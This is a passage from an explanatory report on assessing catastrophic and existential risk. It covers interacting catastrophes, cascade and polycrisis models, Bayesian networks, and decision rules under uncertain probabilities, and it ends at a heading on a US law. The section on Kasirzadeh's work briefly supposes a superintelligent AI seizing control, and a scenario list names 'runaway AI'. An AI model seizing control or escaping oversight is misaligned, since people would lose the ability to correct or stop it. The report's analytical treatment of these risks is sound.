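Causally unrelated dangers can still affect one another through the cost of preventing them. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government facing several major catastrophes cannot decide which to avert by comparing the benefit and cost of averting each one separately. Even if every project's benefit exceeds its cost, carrying out all of them may be a mistake.

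Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a later date unless people avert them. Each would halve consumption, which is everything people buy and use. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and later. Consumption starts at 1, and welfare is

−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

This formula makes a loss hurt more when people are already poor.

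| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

In an example with two possible catastrophes, averting each one costs 35 per cent of consumption. If people expect to suffer one anyway, they would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert the other, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to avert just one, because once people have paid for that, averting the second is worth only 33 per cent of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

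The general proof allows for any number of catastrophes, which arrive at random and can happen more than once. With the same attitude to losses, expected welfare over the whole future is −1/D. D is a positive number, and each type of catastrophe reduces it by a fixed amount that depends on how often it strikes and how much it destroys. Averting a catastrophe restores its amount, so the benefits of averting several add up. Each project also takes a share of consumption, and a second project takes its share of what the first has left, so the costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest score:

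score = (1 + sum of benefits) × (product of the shares of consumption left)

A project's benefit is w/(1 − w), where w is the largest share of consumption people would give up for it. If people are more averse to losses, the formula raises 1 − w and the remaining shares to a higher power.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to three catastrophes. Averting catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth up to half of consumption. Averting either B or C costs a fifth of consumption and is worth up to three-eighths. Under the rule, the benefits are therefore 1 for A and 0.6 each for B and C.

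| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of benefits | Share of consumption left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 0.533 | 1.39 |
| B and C | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 0.427 | 1.37 |

A is the best single project, but the best plan is to do B and C without A. A government that started with the most valuable project and kept adding the next best would miss this plan. It would choose A, then B, and then stop, because adding C would lower the score. In general, the only sure method is to check every possible set of projects, and with seven catastrophes there are 128 possible sets.

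Martin and Pindyck tried this with rough figures for a major virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With the attitude to losses used above, a government should avert all of them except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With much stronger aversion to losses, it should avert the climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They regard the degree of aversion as a choice for policymakers, so better science alone could not settle which list is right. They describe their inputs as speculative. For example, they assume that a climate catastrophe arrives at a constant rate, on average once in 250 years, although they think the rate is more likely to rise.

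In this model, other dangers increase the value of preventing a catastrophe. People in the two-catastrophe example would pay 40 per cent to avert one if the other remained, but only 33 per cent if it were the only one. Thorstad, by contrast, found that background risk makes prevention less valuable. The results are compatible because they concern different losses. Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors poorer, so they value what remains more highly. Thorstad considers extinction, and escaping one extinction is worth less if another is likely to follow.

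The proof matters most for proposals to eliminate dangers entirely at a cost of several per cent of total consumption. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost well under 1 per cent of American output and remove only part of the risk, so the ordinary test is still a good approximation for it. The test is exact if people care only about proportional losses, so that losing half their consumption is equally bad whether they are rich or poor.

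Martin and Pindyck can account for a policy that averts two catastrophes by treating the two as one. But their main model assumes that catastrophes strike independently, so in it a war never makes a pandemic more likely. To include both kinds of interaction, an assessor would need the shared budget from their model and the conditional probabilities from the worked example.

### A model of cascades to 2075

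In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad of Stanford University tried to model how disasters cascade. They asked how many disasters would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They started from five scenarios for the next 50 years: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, the escape of synthetic organisms, and a world war.

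Undheim and Ahmad then chose 19 indicators of technology, the economy, society, health, ecology and government, and extended their past trends to 2075. For each story, they changed the indicators' growth rates by a fixed proportion, up to 50 per cent for a severe effect. They based the length of a slump on the Great Depression, with the worst effects lasting five to seven years. For combinations of stories, they made growth negative and allowed very little recovery before 2075. For a "monster" scenario, in which everything goes wrong, they multiplied the damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3.

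Undheim and Ahmad report that the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but that several close together around the middle of the period could cause a depression with no visible recovery. Most of this difference comes from their assumptions about growth. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year roughly doubles in 25 years. If a disaster halves the growth rate, the economy still ends the period 45 per cent larger, but if growth becomes minus 3 per cent, it shrinks by more than half. They generally used slower growth for single disasters and negative growth for combinations, so the model was almost certain to show that combinations are worse.

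Undheim and Ahmad also give different answers to their main question within the paper. The abstract says that three to five simultaneous catastrophes would be enough if they interacted modestly. The discussion says that when two disasters simply did twice the damage of one, severe effects began only with five to seven disasters, and the conclusion says two or more. The number depends on how strongly the disasters interact, which the assessor wanted to find out but Undheim and Ahmad had to assume.

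Economic output is also a poor measure of survival. In the story about synthetic organisms, two laboratory leaks contaminate the Earth, but output keeps rising at or above its normal rate because the model assumes that new biotechnology markets make up for the losses. The model does not count deaths or long-term ecological damage. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that even the monster scenario does not reach extinction.

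The exercise is more useful for raising questions about the order, timing and size of disasters. Hospitals would be working if a laboratory leak happened before a war, but might not be if it happened a year after. But the model provides no independent evidence that two disasters, or five, would be too many.

### Describing the whole system

Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues take a qualitative approach in *Global polycrisis* (2024). A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems, such as food, finance and climate, that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish slow stresses, such as rising inequality, from the sudden events that trigger a crisis. They describe three ways crises can become entangled: shared stresses, a domino effect, and feedback in which each crisis makes the other worse.

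In the worked example, the common causes are shared stresses and the triggers are domino effects. The example has no feedback, because war makes a pandemic more likely but not the reverse. A pandemic could also make war more likely if governments blamed one another for the disease.

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues connect this research to the study of extreme outcomes. They argue that much of this catastrophic risk comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system itself produces. For example, air travel and long supply chains make a country richer, but they also carry diseases and shortages across borders. An assessor who treats a pandemic as an external shock to a stable world will look for ways to stop the pathogen, but may overlook the design of the systems it would disrupt.

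In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) tried to narrow the list of dangers that could spread in this way. They surveyed experts about 302 officially recognised hazards and, from 254 responses, selected ten that could grow into a global catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and international armed conflict. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were not on the official list, and the briefing treats both as making other hazards worse.

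The ten hazards share certain traits, although not every hazard has all of them:

1. They grow exponentially or spread by themselves.
2. They affect several continents at once.
3. Their effects pass rapidly from one sector to another.
4. They change societies irreversibly.
5. They overwhelm the people and services meant to respond.
6. They erode trust and cooperation.
7. Their course is uncertain and complex.
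8. No single government can deal with them alone.
9. Many come from technology.
10. Many are new, or result from economic development.

These traits could help an assessor recognise a danger that is not yet on any list. The fifth and sixth are particularly relevant to interactions, because a disaster that exhausts hospitals or destroys trust between governments leaves people less able to cope with the next one. Stauffer and colleagues also recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that would slow or stop a disaster's growth. One example would be securing laboratories in wartime, which more than halved the total in the worked example.

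The selection of the ten hazards is less convincing. Stauffer and colleagues chose them by how far respondents agreed that they could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on armed conflict thought it could, so it scored 100 per cent. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 people in favour and 39 against. The score measures agreement rather than danger, which may explain why the list includes both harmful algal blooms and nuclear winter. Stauffer and colleagues also derived the traits from the hazards they had selected, without checking how many of the other 292 hazards share them, so nobody knows how well the traits distinguish hazards that escalate from those that do not.

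### Catastrophe by accumulation

All these approaches start with events large enough to count as disasters. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe could also build up from harms that nobody would list as existential risks. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse.

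The smaller disruptions include disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, discrimination and unemployment caused by automation. Researchers usually class these as social or ethical risks and discuss them separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis could reconcile people who focus on these harms with people who focus on existential risk, because work on the smaller harms might also prevent a catastrophe.

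Suppose that a severe financial crash has a one in 10,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society, and that ten AI-related harms each double that chance. The first harm raises the chance to one in 5,000, a change few people would notice, but all ten raise it to about one in ten. If each harm instead adds one in 10,000, all ten raise it to only 11 in 10,000. The case for treating ordinary AI harms as an existential risk depends on whether they multiply one another's effects, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

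Societies also repair themselves. Voters may remove a government that spreads disinformation, and companies fix security flaws after an attack. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Kasirzadeh describes critical thresholds beyond which a society cannot recover, but leaves evaluating them to other work. Without a specified threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because any society that has not collapsed might still be moving towards collapse.

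The hypothesis nevertheless exposes a weakness in adding up hazards. If a weakened society collapsed after a financial crash, an assessor working from a list of hazards would blame the crash. She would then recommend better bank regulation, which would not repair the earlier damage that made the crash fatal.

### Joining the two in a small network

Both approaches become unmanageable as the number of dangers grows. The ten UN hazards, climate change and AI make 12 items, each of which may or may not happen, so there are 4,096 possible combinations. A full calculation would need a probability for nearly every one. A diagram of the same 12 items can have up to 132 arrows connecting them. If an assessor draws most of the arrows, the diagram will be hard to dispute, but a government won't be able to use it to decide which connection to break first.

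A Bayesian network, which links causes to effects and attaches probabilities to each link, can reduce both problems if the assessor keeps it small. A panel first describes scenarios and draws an arrow only where it can explain how one event would affect another. If no item has more than two direct causes, 12 items need at most 48 probabilities. The panel then gives each probability as a range, with reasons. The range should be wide where the evidence is poor, as with the effect of AI on nuclear war.

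The worked example is already a network of this kind, with arrows from war to pandemic and from both to existential catastrophe. The next table gives each of its five probabilities an invented range and shows how the total, originally 0.525 per cent, changes when one probability varies and the others keep their original values.

| Probability | Range | Total at the bottom of the range | Total at the top |
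|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe after both disasters | 2 to 50% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| War | 5 to 20% | 0.29% | 1.00% |
| Pandemic, if there is a war | 5 to 40% | 0.24% | 0.91% |
| Existential catastrophe after one disaster | 0.1 to 2% | 0.41% | 0.65% |
| Pandemic, if there is no war | 2 to 10% | 0.50% | 0.57% |

The chance of a pandemic in peacetime is probably the easiest of these to study, but it hardly affects the total. A research funder would learn more by asking how a society that had just fought a nuclear war would cope with a disease. People who study vulnerability are well placed to answer that question, which is about hospitals, food and government.

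The total is about 0.01 per cent if all five probabilities are at the bottom of their ranges and 4.4 per cent if all are at the top, so nobody should publish 0.525 per cent as an estimate of the risk. Some comparisons hold despite this uncertainty. With the original values, halving the chance of war lowers the total by about 0.24 percentage points, and halving the chance of a pandemic, in both peace and war, lowers it by about 0.21. Algebra shows that halving the chance of war lowers the total more whenever war is more likely than a peacetime pandemic, whatever the other three probabilities are. A government choosing between the two would still need to know what each measure costs.

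The network cannot represent feedback directly, because its arrows cannot form a loop. To show that pandemics and war each make the other more likely, the assessor has to divide the century into periods, so that a pandemic in one decade affects the chance of war in the next. This multiplies the number of probabilities again, so she should do it only for the few loops that seem most dangerous.

Ranges also do not account for arrows missing from the network. In the worked example, leaving out the arrow from war to pandemic reduces the total from 0.525 to 0.24 per cent, and the result looks just as precise. Before using the network, the panel can ask people who did not help build it how each pair of disasters might be connected, and add an arrow for any connection they can explain.

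## Choosing what to do when the probabilities are unreliable

A funder may have to decide whether to pay for a protective measure long before experts agree about the risk. Philosophers, economists and engineers have proposed several rules for making such decisions. The rules often recommend the same thing, so it helps to find out when they differ before arguing about which is right.

### One programme at two prices

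Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and experts put its probability between 0.1 and 5 per cent. A programme that halved this probability would have an expected benefit of half the probability multiplied by 1,000, which is between 0.5 and 25 units.

An assessor who maximises expected value needs a single probability. If she takes the midpoint of the range, 2.55 per cent, the expected benefit is 12.75 units. If the programme costs 2 units, the expected net benefit is 10.75, so she funds it. If it costs 15, the expected net benefit is −2.25, so she does not.

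Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. If the assessor looks only at final outcomes, she will reject the programme whatever it costs, because the disaster might happen anyway and she would then lose the cost as well as the 1,000 units. A more useful version compares expected losses at the worst probability in the range, which is 5 per cent. The expected loss is then 50 without the programme and 25 plus the cost with it. With the programme, the total is 27 if the cost is 2 and 40 if it is 15, so she funds it in both cases.

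Under minimax regret, the assessor calculates how much worse each option would be than the best option at each possible probability. This shortfall is the option's regret, and she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Cost | Largest regret from funding (probability 0.1%) | Largest regret from refusing (probability 5%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 25 − 2 = 23 | Fund |
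| 15 | 15 − 0.5 = 14.5 | 25 − 15 = 10 | Refuse |

The three rules therefore agree at the lower price and disagree at the higher one.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 12.75 | Fund | Refuse |
| Maximin over the range | 25 | Fund | Fund |
| Minimax regret | 12.75 | Fund | Refuse |

All three methods support the programme if it costs less than 12.75 and oppose it if it costs more than 25. The choice of method matters most when the cost is close to the disputed benefit. If a measure costs far less than most of the estimated benefits, an assessor can recommend it without deciding which method is right.

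Minimax regret and the midpoint rule always give the same answer when there are only two options and the benefit is proportional to the probability, so their agreement is not independent support for that answer.

### Where the rules fail

The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers who face uncertain probabilities to make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. The main worry about this advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe it in *Tough enough?*, is that the best policy under one guess may be catastrophic in expectation under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.

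The guess itself can also be arbitrary. In the example, the experts' highest estimate is 50 times their lowest. An assessor who thinks in orders of magnitude would find the middle by multiplying the two and taking the square root. This gives about 0.7 per cent, which lowers the highest acceptable cost from 12.75 to 3.5. Two people who both maximise expected value could then disagree about a programme costing 10 only because they found the middle of the same range differently.

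Some philosophers would keep the whole set of probabilities. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one of them. At a cost of 15, funding is best if the risk is above 3 per cent and refusing is best if it is below, so the assessor may do either. Under a conservative rule, an option must be best on every probability, so she may do neither. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set to a committee in which any one member can approve an option under the liberal rule, or block it under the conservative rule.

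Under maximin, the most pessimistic panel member determines the result. If another expert joins the panel and puts the risk at 10 per cent, the highest acceptable cost doubles to 50, whatever the others think. A funder who uses this rule should therefore choose the panel carefully.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose a second programme would remove the whole risk for 30 units. If the risk is 5 per cent, refusing both programmes now has a regret of 20, because the second programme would have replaced an expected loss of 50 with a cost of 30. The largest regret is still 14.5 for the original programme and is 29 for the new one. Under minimax regret, the assessor who refused to pay 15 for the original programme should now pay it, although she has learned nothing new about the programme or the disaster.

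### Precautionary principles

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild version of the precautionary principle does not specify which measures are worth their cost. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters showed that it was safe.

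The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including regulation. A government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may cause people to burn more coal, which is also dangerous. These versions seem to give guidance only because people notice some of the dangers and ignore the rest. For catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, Sunstein accepted a narrower principle, under which regulators may try to eliminate the worst possible outcome if they consider the cost.

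In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when maximin is reasonable. He took the first three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added the fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
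4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

These conditions explain why maximin seems sensible in some cases and absurd in others. Paying 15 units for the programme in the example may be reasonable for a rich country that would barely miss the money. If the same 15 units would otherwise pay for hospitals, the second condition fails, and so does the case for maximin. The fourth condition prevents people from using far-fetched outcomes to justify extreme measures. But deciding which outcomes are realistic already involves a rough judgement of probability.

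In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the related principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, bases this on the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Emergency doctors investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

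He applies the principle to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI, 0.38 per cent, is 38,000 times that bound.

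This argues strongly against dismissing the danger, but less strongly for any particular response. Investigating a false alarm wastes little, so it should take little evidence to justify an investigation. Halting a technology could cause large losses, and might prevent people from using it against other dangers.

### When waiting is also dangerous

Some choices carry a risk of catastrophe either way. Research on dangerous viruses could help doctors prepare for a pandemic or could start one. Solar geoengineering could mask severe warming, but if a war stopped it, the warming would return quickly. Gardiner's second condition fails in such cases because the cautious-looking option does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Emergency measures against a catastrophe can also be dangerous if governments use them to take powers they never give up.

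The next table uses invented figures for a new technology that would remove an older danger. The government can deploy it now, wait ten years, or run a limited trial that catches most faults but leaves half of the older danger in place. Each figure is the probability of a catastrophe during those ten years.

| Choice | Risk from the technology | Risk from the older danger | Total at the top of the ranges | Total at the midpoints |
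|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.1 to 5% | None | 5% | 2.55% |
| Wait | None | 0.1 to 4% | 4% | 2.05% |
| Run a trial | 0.1 to 1.5% | 0.05 to 2% | 3.5% | 1.83% |

Without the trial, waiting looks safer than deploying by either measure. But if one more expert raises the top estimate for the older danger from 4 to 6 per cent, the totals for waiting rise to 6 and 3.05 per cent, and deploying looks safer. A single opinion would then change which option is called "precautionary". The trial is the best of the three options either way, so the government would gain more by looking for such an option than by choosing between maximin and expected value.

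A trial helps only if people can stop it when something goes wrong, as engineers can by grounding an aircraft. Nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread. When a technology can't be stopped after its release, even a small first step may carry most of the risk.

### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making around 2000 for problems in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They used computers to test policies in thousands of possible futures, rather than the two or three that scenario planners often consider, and looked for policies that performed reasonably well in most of them.

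Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for efficient technology:

1. They built a model in which many different people decide how to use energy.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range and used a search algorithm to select 1,611 combinations of values.
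4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.
5. They searched the full range of possibilities for cases that would overturn their conclusions.

The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people had different preferences and either learned about new technologies by adopting them or made them cheaper by using them more widely. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how likely severe climate damage and these economic effects would have to be for the combined policy to be better.

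That kind of map may be the method's most useful product. In the example at the start of this section, a programme that costs 15 is worth funding if the risk is above 3 per cent. Officials can debate whether the risk is above 3 per cent without agreeing on its exact size.

The method also encourages people to invent new options. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes planners who compare flood walls across many futures and use the first results to think of new ways to arrange them.

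Analysts who have compared the options still need a rule for choosing one. Many supporters of these methods recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines this as deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

The answer can depend on what counts as good enough. Suppose the programme costs 15 units and the funder will accept a total expected loss, including that cost, of up to 20. Refusing keeps the loss within that limit for any risk up to 2 per cent, but funding does so only up to 1 per cent, so she refuses. If she will accept a loss of up to 40 units, funding is good enough over the whole range of probabilities and refusing only up to 4 per cent, so she funds the programme. Mogensen and Thorstad found no instructions from Lempert's group for setting the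 limit, and presume that decision-makers choose their own.

### Is robustness a separate principle?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing brings back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To judge which option is acceptable across more of a range of probabilities, an assessor needs a way to measure parts of that range. If she gives equal weight to every probability between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and treats those weights as probabilities, they average to 2.55 per cent, which is the kind of single estimate she said the evidence could not support.

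She could reply that the evidence is too vague to support any single probability, so no probability in the range is the correct one. The weights would then measure how widely a policy is acceptable, not how likely anything is. Mogensen and Thorstad think this might work, but point out that supporters of the method often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply is weaker still when analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

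Even with equal weights, though, robust satisficing uses a different criterion from expected value, because it considers how wide a range of probabilities gives an acceptable result and ignores how far each result is above or below the limit. With a limit of 40 units, the funder accepts a programme that she would refuse if she maximised expected value at the midpoint.

Mogensen and Thorstad find some support in voting theory for counting acceptable results. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot has two versions of the mixture and its supporters divide equally, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax wins. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. If each probability in a range is treated as a voter, robust satisficing resembles approval voting, and a policy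 does not lose merely because a similar one is also on the list.

There is little evidence of how well the rule works in practice, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen with it. The case for testing policies against many futures is stronger, since an analyst can run those tests and then choose by expected value.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Maximising expected value can lead to bizarre choices when the possible gain has no limit. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is about one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was lower, the mugger could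 have made up for it by promising more days.

Some estimates of the value of preventing extinction multiply an enormous number of future lives by a minute reduction in risk. Cremer and Kemp complain that those who reason this way have no principled guidance on when to prioritise people alive today.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. But whether a danger falls below the threshold depends on how finely the assessor divides the possibilities. For example, with a threshold of one in a million, she would count a danger that has a one in 50,000 chance of happening. If she divided the same danger into 100 equally likely ways it could happen, each would have a chance of one in five million, and she would ignore them all.

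In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) repair this version of the rule by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes that are at least as extreme before applying the threshold. They still find the repaired rule implausible, for reasons that apply to any rule that avoids such gambles. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its previous value. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

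Anyone who compares such gambles has to accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** it can be right to give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- **Timidity:** it can be right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny fall in the chance of getting something.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

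The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on total value, so that beyond some point more happy years or lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of saving people here could then depend on events in distant galaxies. If enough good things had already happened there, total value would be close to its limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would have only trivial value.

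Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can use $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or to fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

He distrusts the intuition that this is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

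Another objection is that a person makes too few decisions in one lifetime to expect any such gamble to succeed. Wilkinson answers that many different people make moral decisions, so if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed. This is more convincing when the outcomes are independent. If the gambles all depend on the same fact about the universe, they will all succeed or all fail.

Wilkinson admits that someone could resist his simplest argument, which resembles the devil's trades, by accepting that at some point no gain can make up for a slightly lower probability. He thinks his other arguments are harder to resist. One starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, multiplying all the values in both by the same amount should not reverse their order. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must either deny this principle or let tiny changes in probability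 decide which gamble is better.

These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but they do not show that an assessor should trust a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Price's short reply to Pascal's mugging gives her more useful advice, which is to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. The mugger has no relevant expertise, whereas the engineers who warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had designed the part that failed. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100.

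Price's advice helps to separate the philosophical problem from most practical decisions. It does not solve the problem, since an expert could sincerely report a tiny chance of an immense loss. He observes that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny, so Pascal's mugging is a poor reason to dismiss them.

An assessor can also cap the value she assigns to the future and check whether a measure is still worthwhile. If it is worthwhile only at values above the cap, she has good reason to reject it until its supporters have better evidence that it would work.

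### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. In a 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he proved that, under certain assumptions, people today should be willing to give up an unlimited share of their consumption to secure a little more for the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

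The theorem depends on two conditions. The first is that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people become poorer. The second is a "fat tail", meaning that the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes fall too slowly to offset the greater harm. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when scientists have to estimate how variable the climate is from limited data, because they can never rule out extremes with much confidence.

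The table shows how this works with invented probabilities and the welfare formula −1/consumption, with consumption starting at 1.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Welfare | Probability × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | −10 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | −100 | −0.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.25% | −1,000 | −2.5 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.125% | −10,000 | −12.5 |

Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but ten times as bad, so it adds five times as much to the expected loss. If the table continues forever, the total grows without limit. Weitzman's theorem concerns the value of one extra unit of future consumption, which rises even faster, becoming 100 times as great under this formula each time consumption falls by 90%.

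William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. He rejected its assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having none. That assumption implies that societies would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin from any cause, and they do not behave like that. In the same year, Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra unit has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, so the shape of the tail matters less than the theorem suggests.

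John Horowitz and Andreas Lange instead objected that even if the first unit saved for the future were infinitely valuable, later units would not be, because the first would already have protected people from having nothing. The best amount to save would therefore still be finite.

Weitzman did not think that societies should spend everything they have on the climate. He proposed limiting the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but found that the result then depended heavily on this value. The expected loss in the table likewise depends on the worst loss allowed. It is 3.1 if the table stops at a fall to one-thousandth, and 15.6 if it stops one row later. His critics are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but removing it leaves the assessor with a figure that depends on how bad she thinks the worst outcome would be, which she cannot learn from climate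 data.

### Cluelessness

In the examples so far, everyone knows whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers what to do when even this is unclear.

She begins with a case she thinks is harmless. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delay changes which children they later conceive, and so changes the rest of history. These effects will probably not cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to move further from zero as their number grows. But there is no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will. The unknown effects therefore favour neither choice in expectation, and the helper can decide based on the effects she can foresee.

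Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with because there are specific reasons to think the indirect effects favour one option, specific reasons to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population. Outside funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide good health care themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the assessor cannot assume that they cancel out.

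Existential risk has many such cases. For example, research that makes AI safer may also make it more useful and speed up its spread. Suppose experts think the programme in the first example could halve the risk or could raise it by a quarter. If the original risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss with the programme could be as high as 62.5 plus the cost, compared with 50 without it. The assessor should now refuse the programme under maximin even if it is free, although maximin was the rule most favourable to it when everyone agreed it would help. At a cost of 2, the largest regret is 14.5 from funding and 23 from refusing, so she should still fund it under minimax regret.

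Greaves considers three ways to handle cases where the best option depends on which probabilities in a set are used. One makes every option permissible, and another makes none of them permissible. She finds that neither explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since in both cases the person might as well pick at random. On the third, it is indeterminate which option is permissible, and Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining the discomfort.

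She is unsure how much this should worry people. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people accept that they must use their judgement. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

A funder can reduce the problem by preferring measures whose likely side effects would mostly reduce risk too. Food stores are a good candidate because they would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Even they are open to dispute, since critics of civil defence argued during the Cold War that leaders who expected their people to survive might be more willing to risk a war.

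## Using the assessments in governments and companies

Officials who assess existential risk seldom choose their method freely, because a law may list what they must report and their department may deal with only one hazard. Since 2022 an American law has required both probabilities and descriptions of catastrophic risks, but the first assessment under it gave likelihoods for only some of the hazards. Britain publishes likelihoods for dozens of hazards, but these extend only a few years ahead. Companies that develop AI mostly avoid probabilities and base their decisions on what their models can do.

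### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

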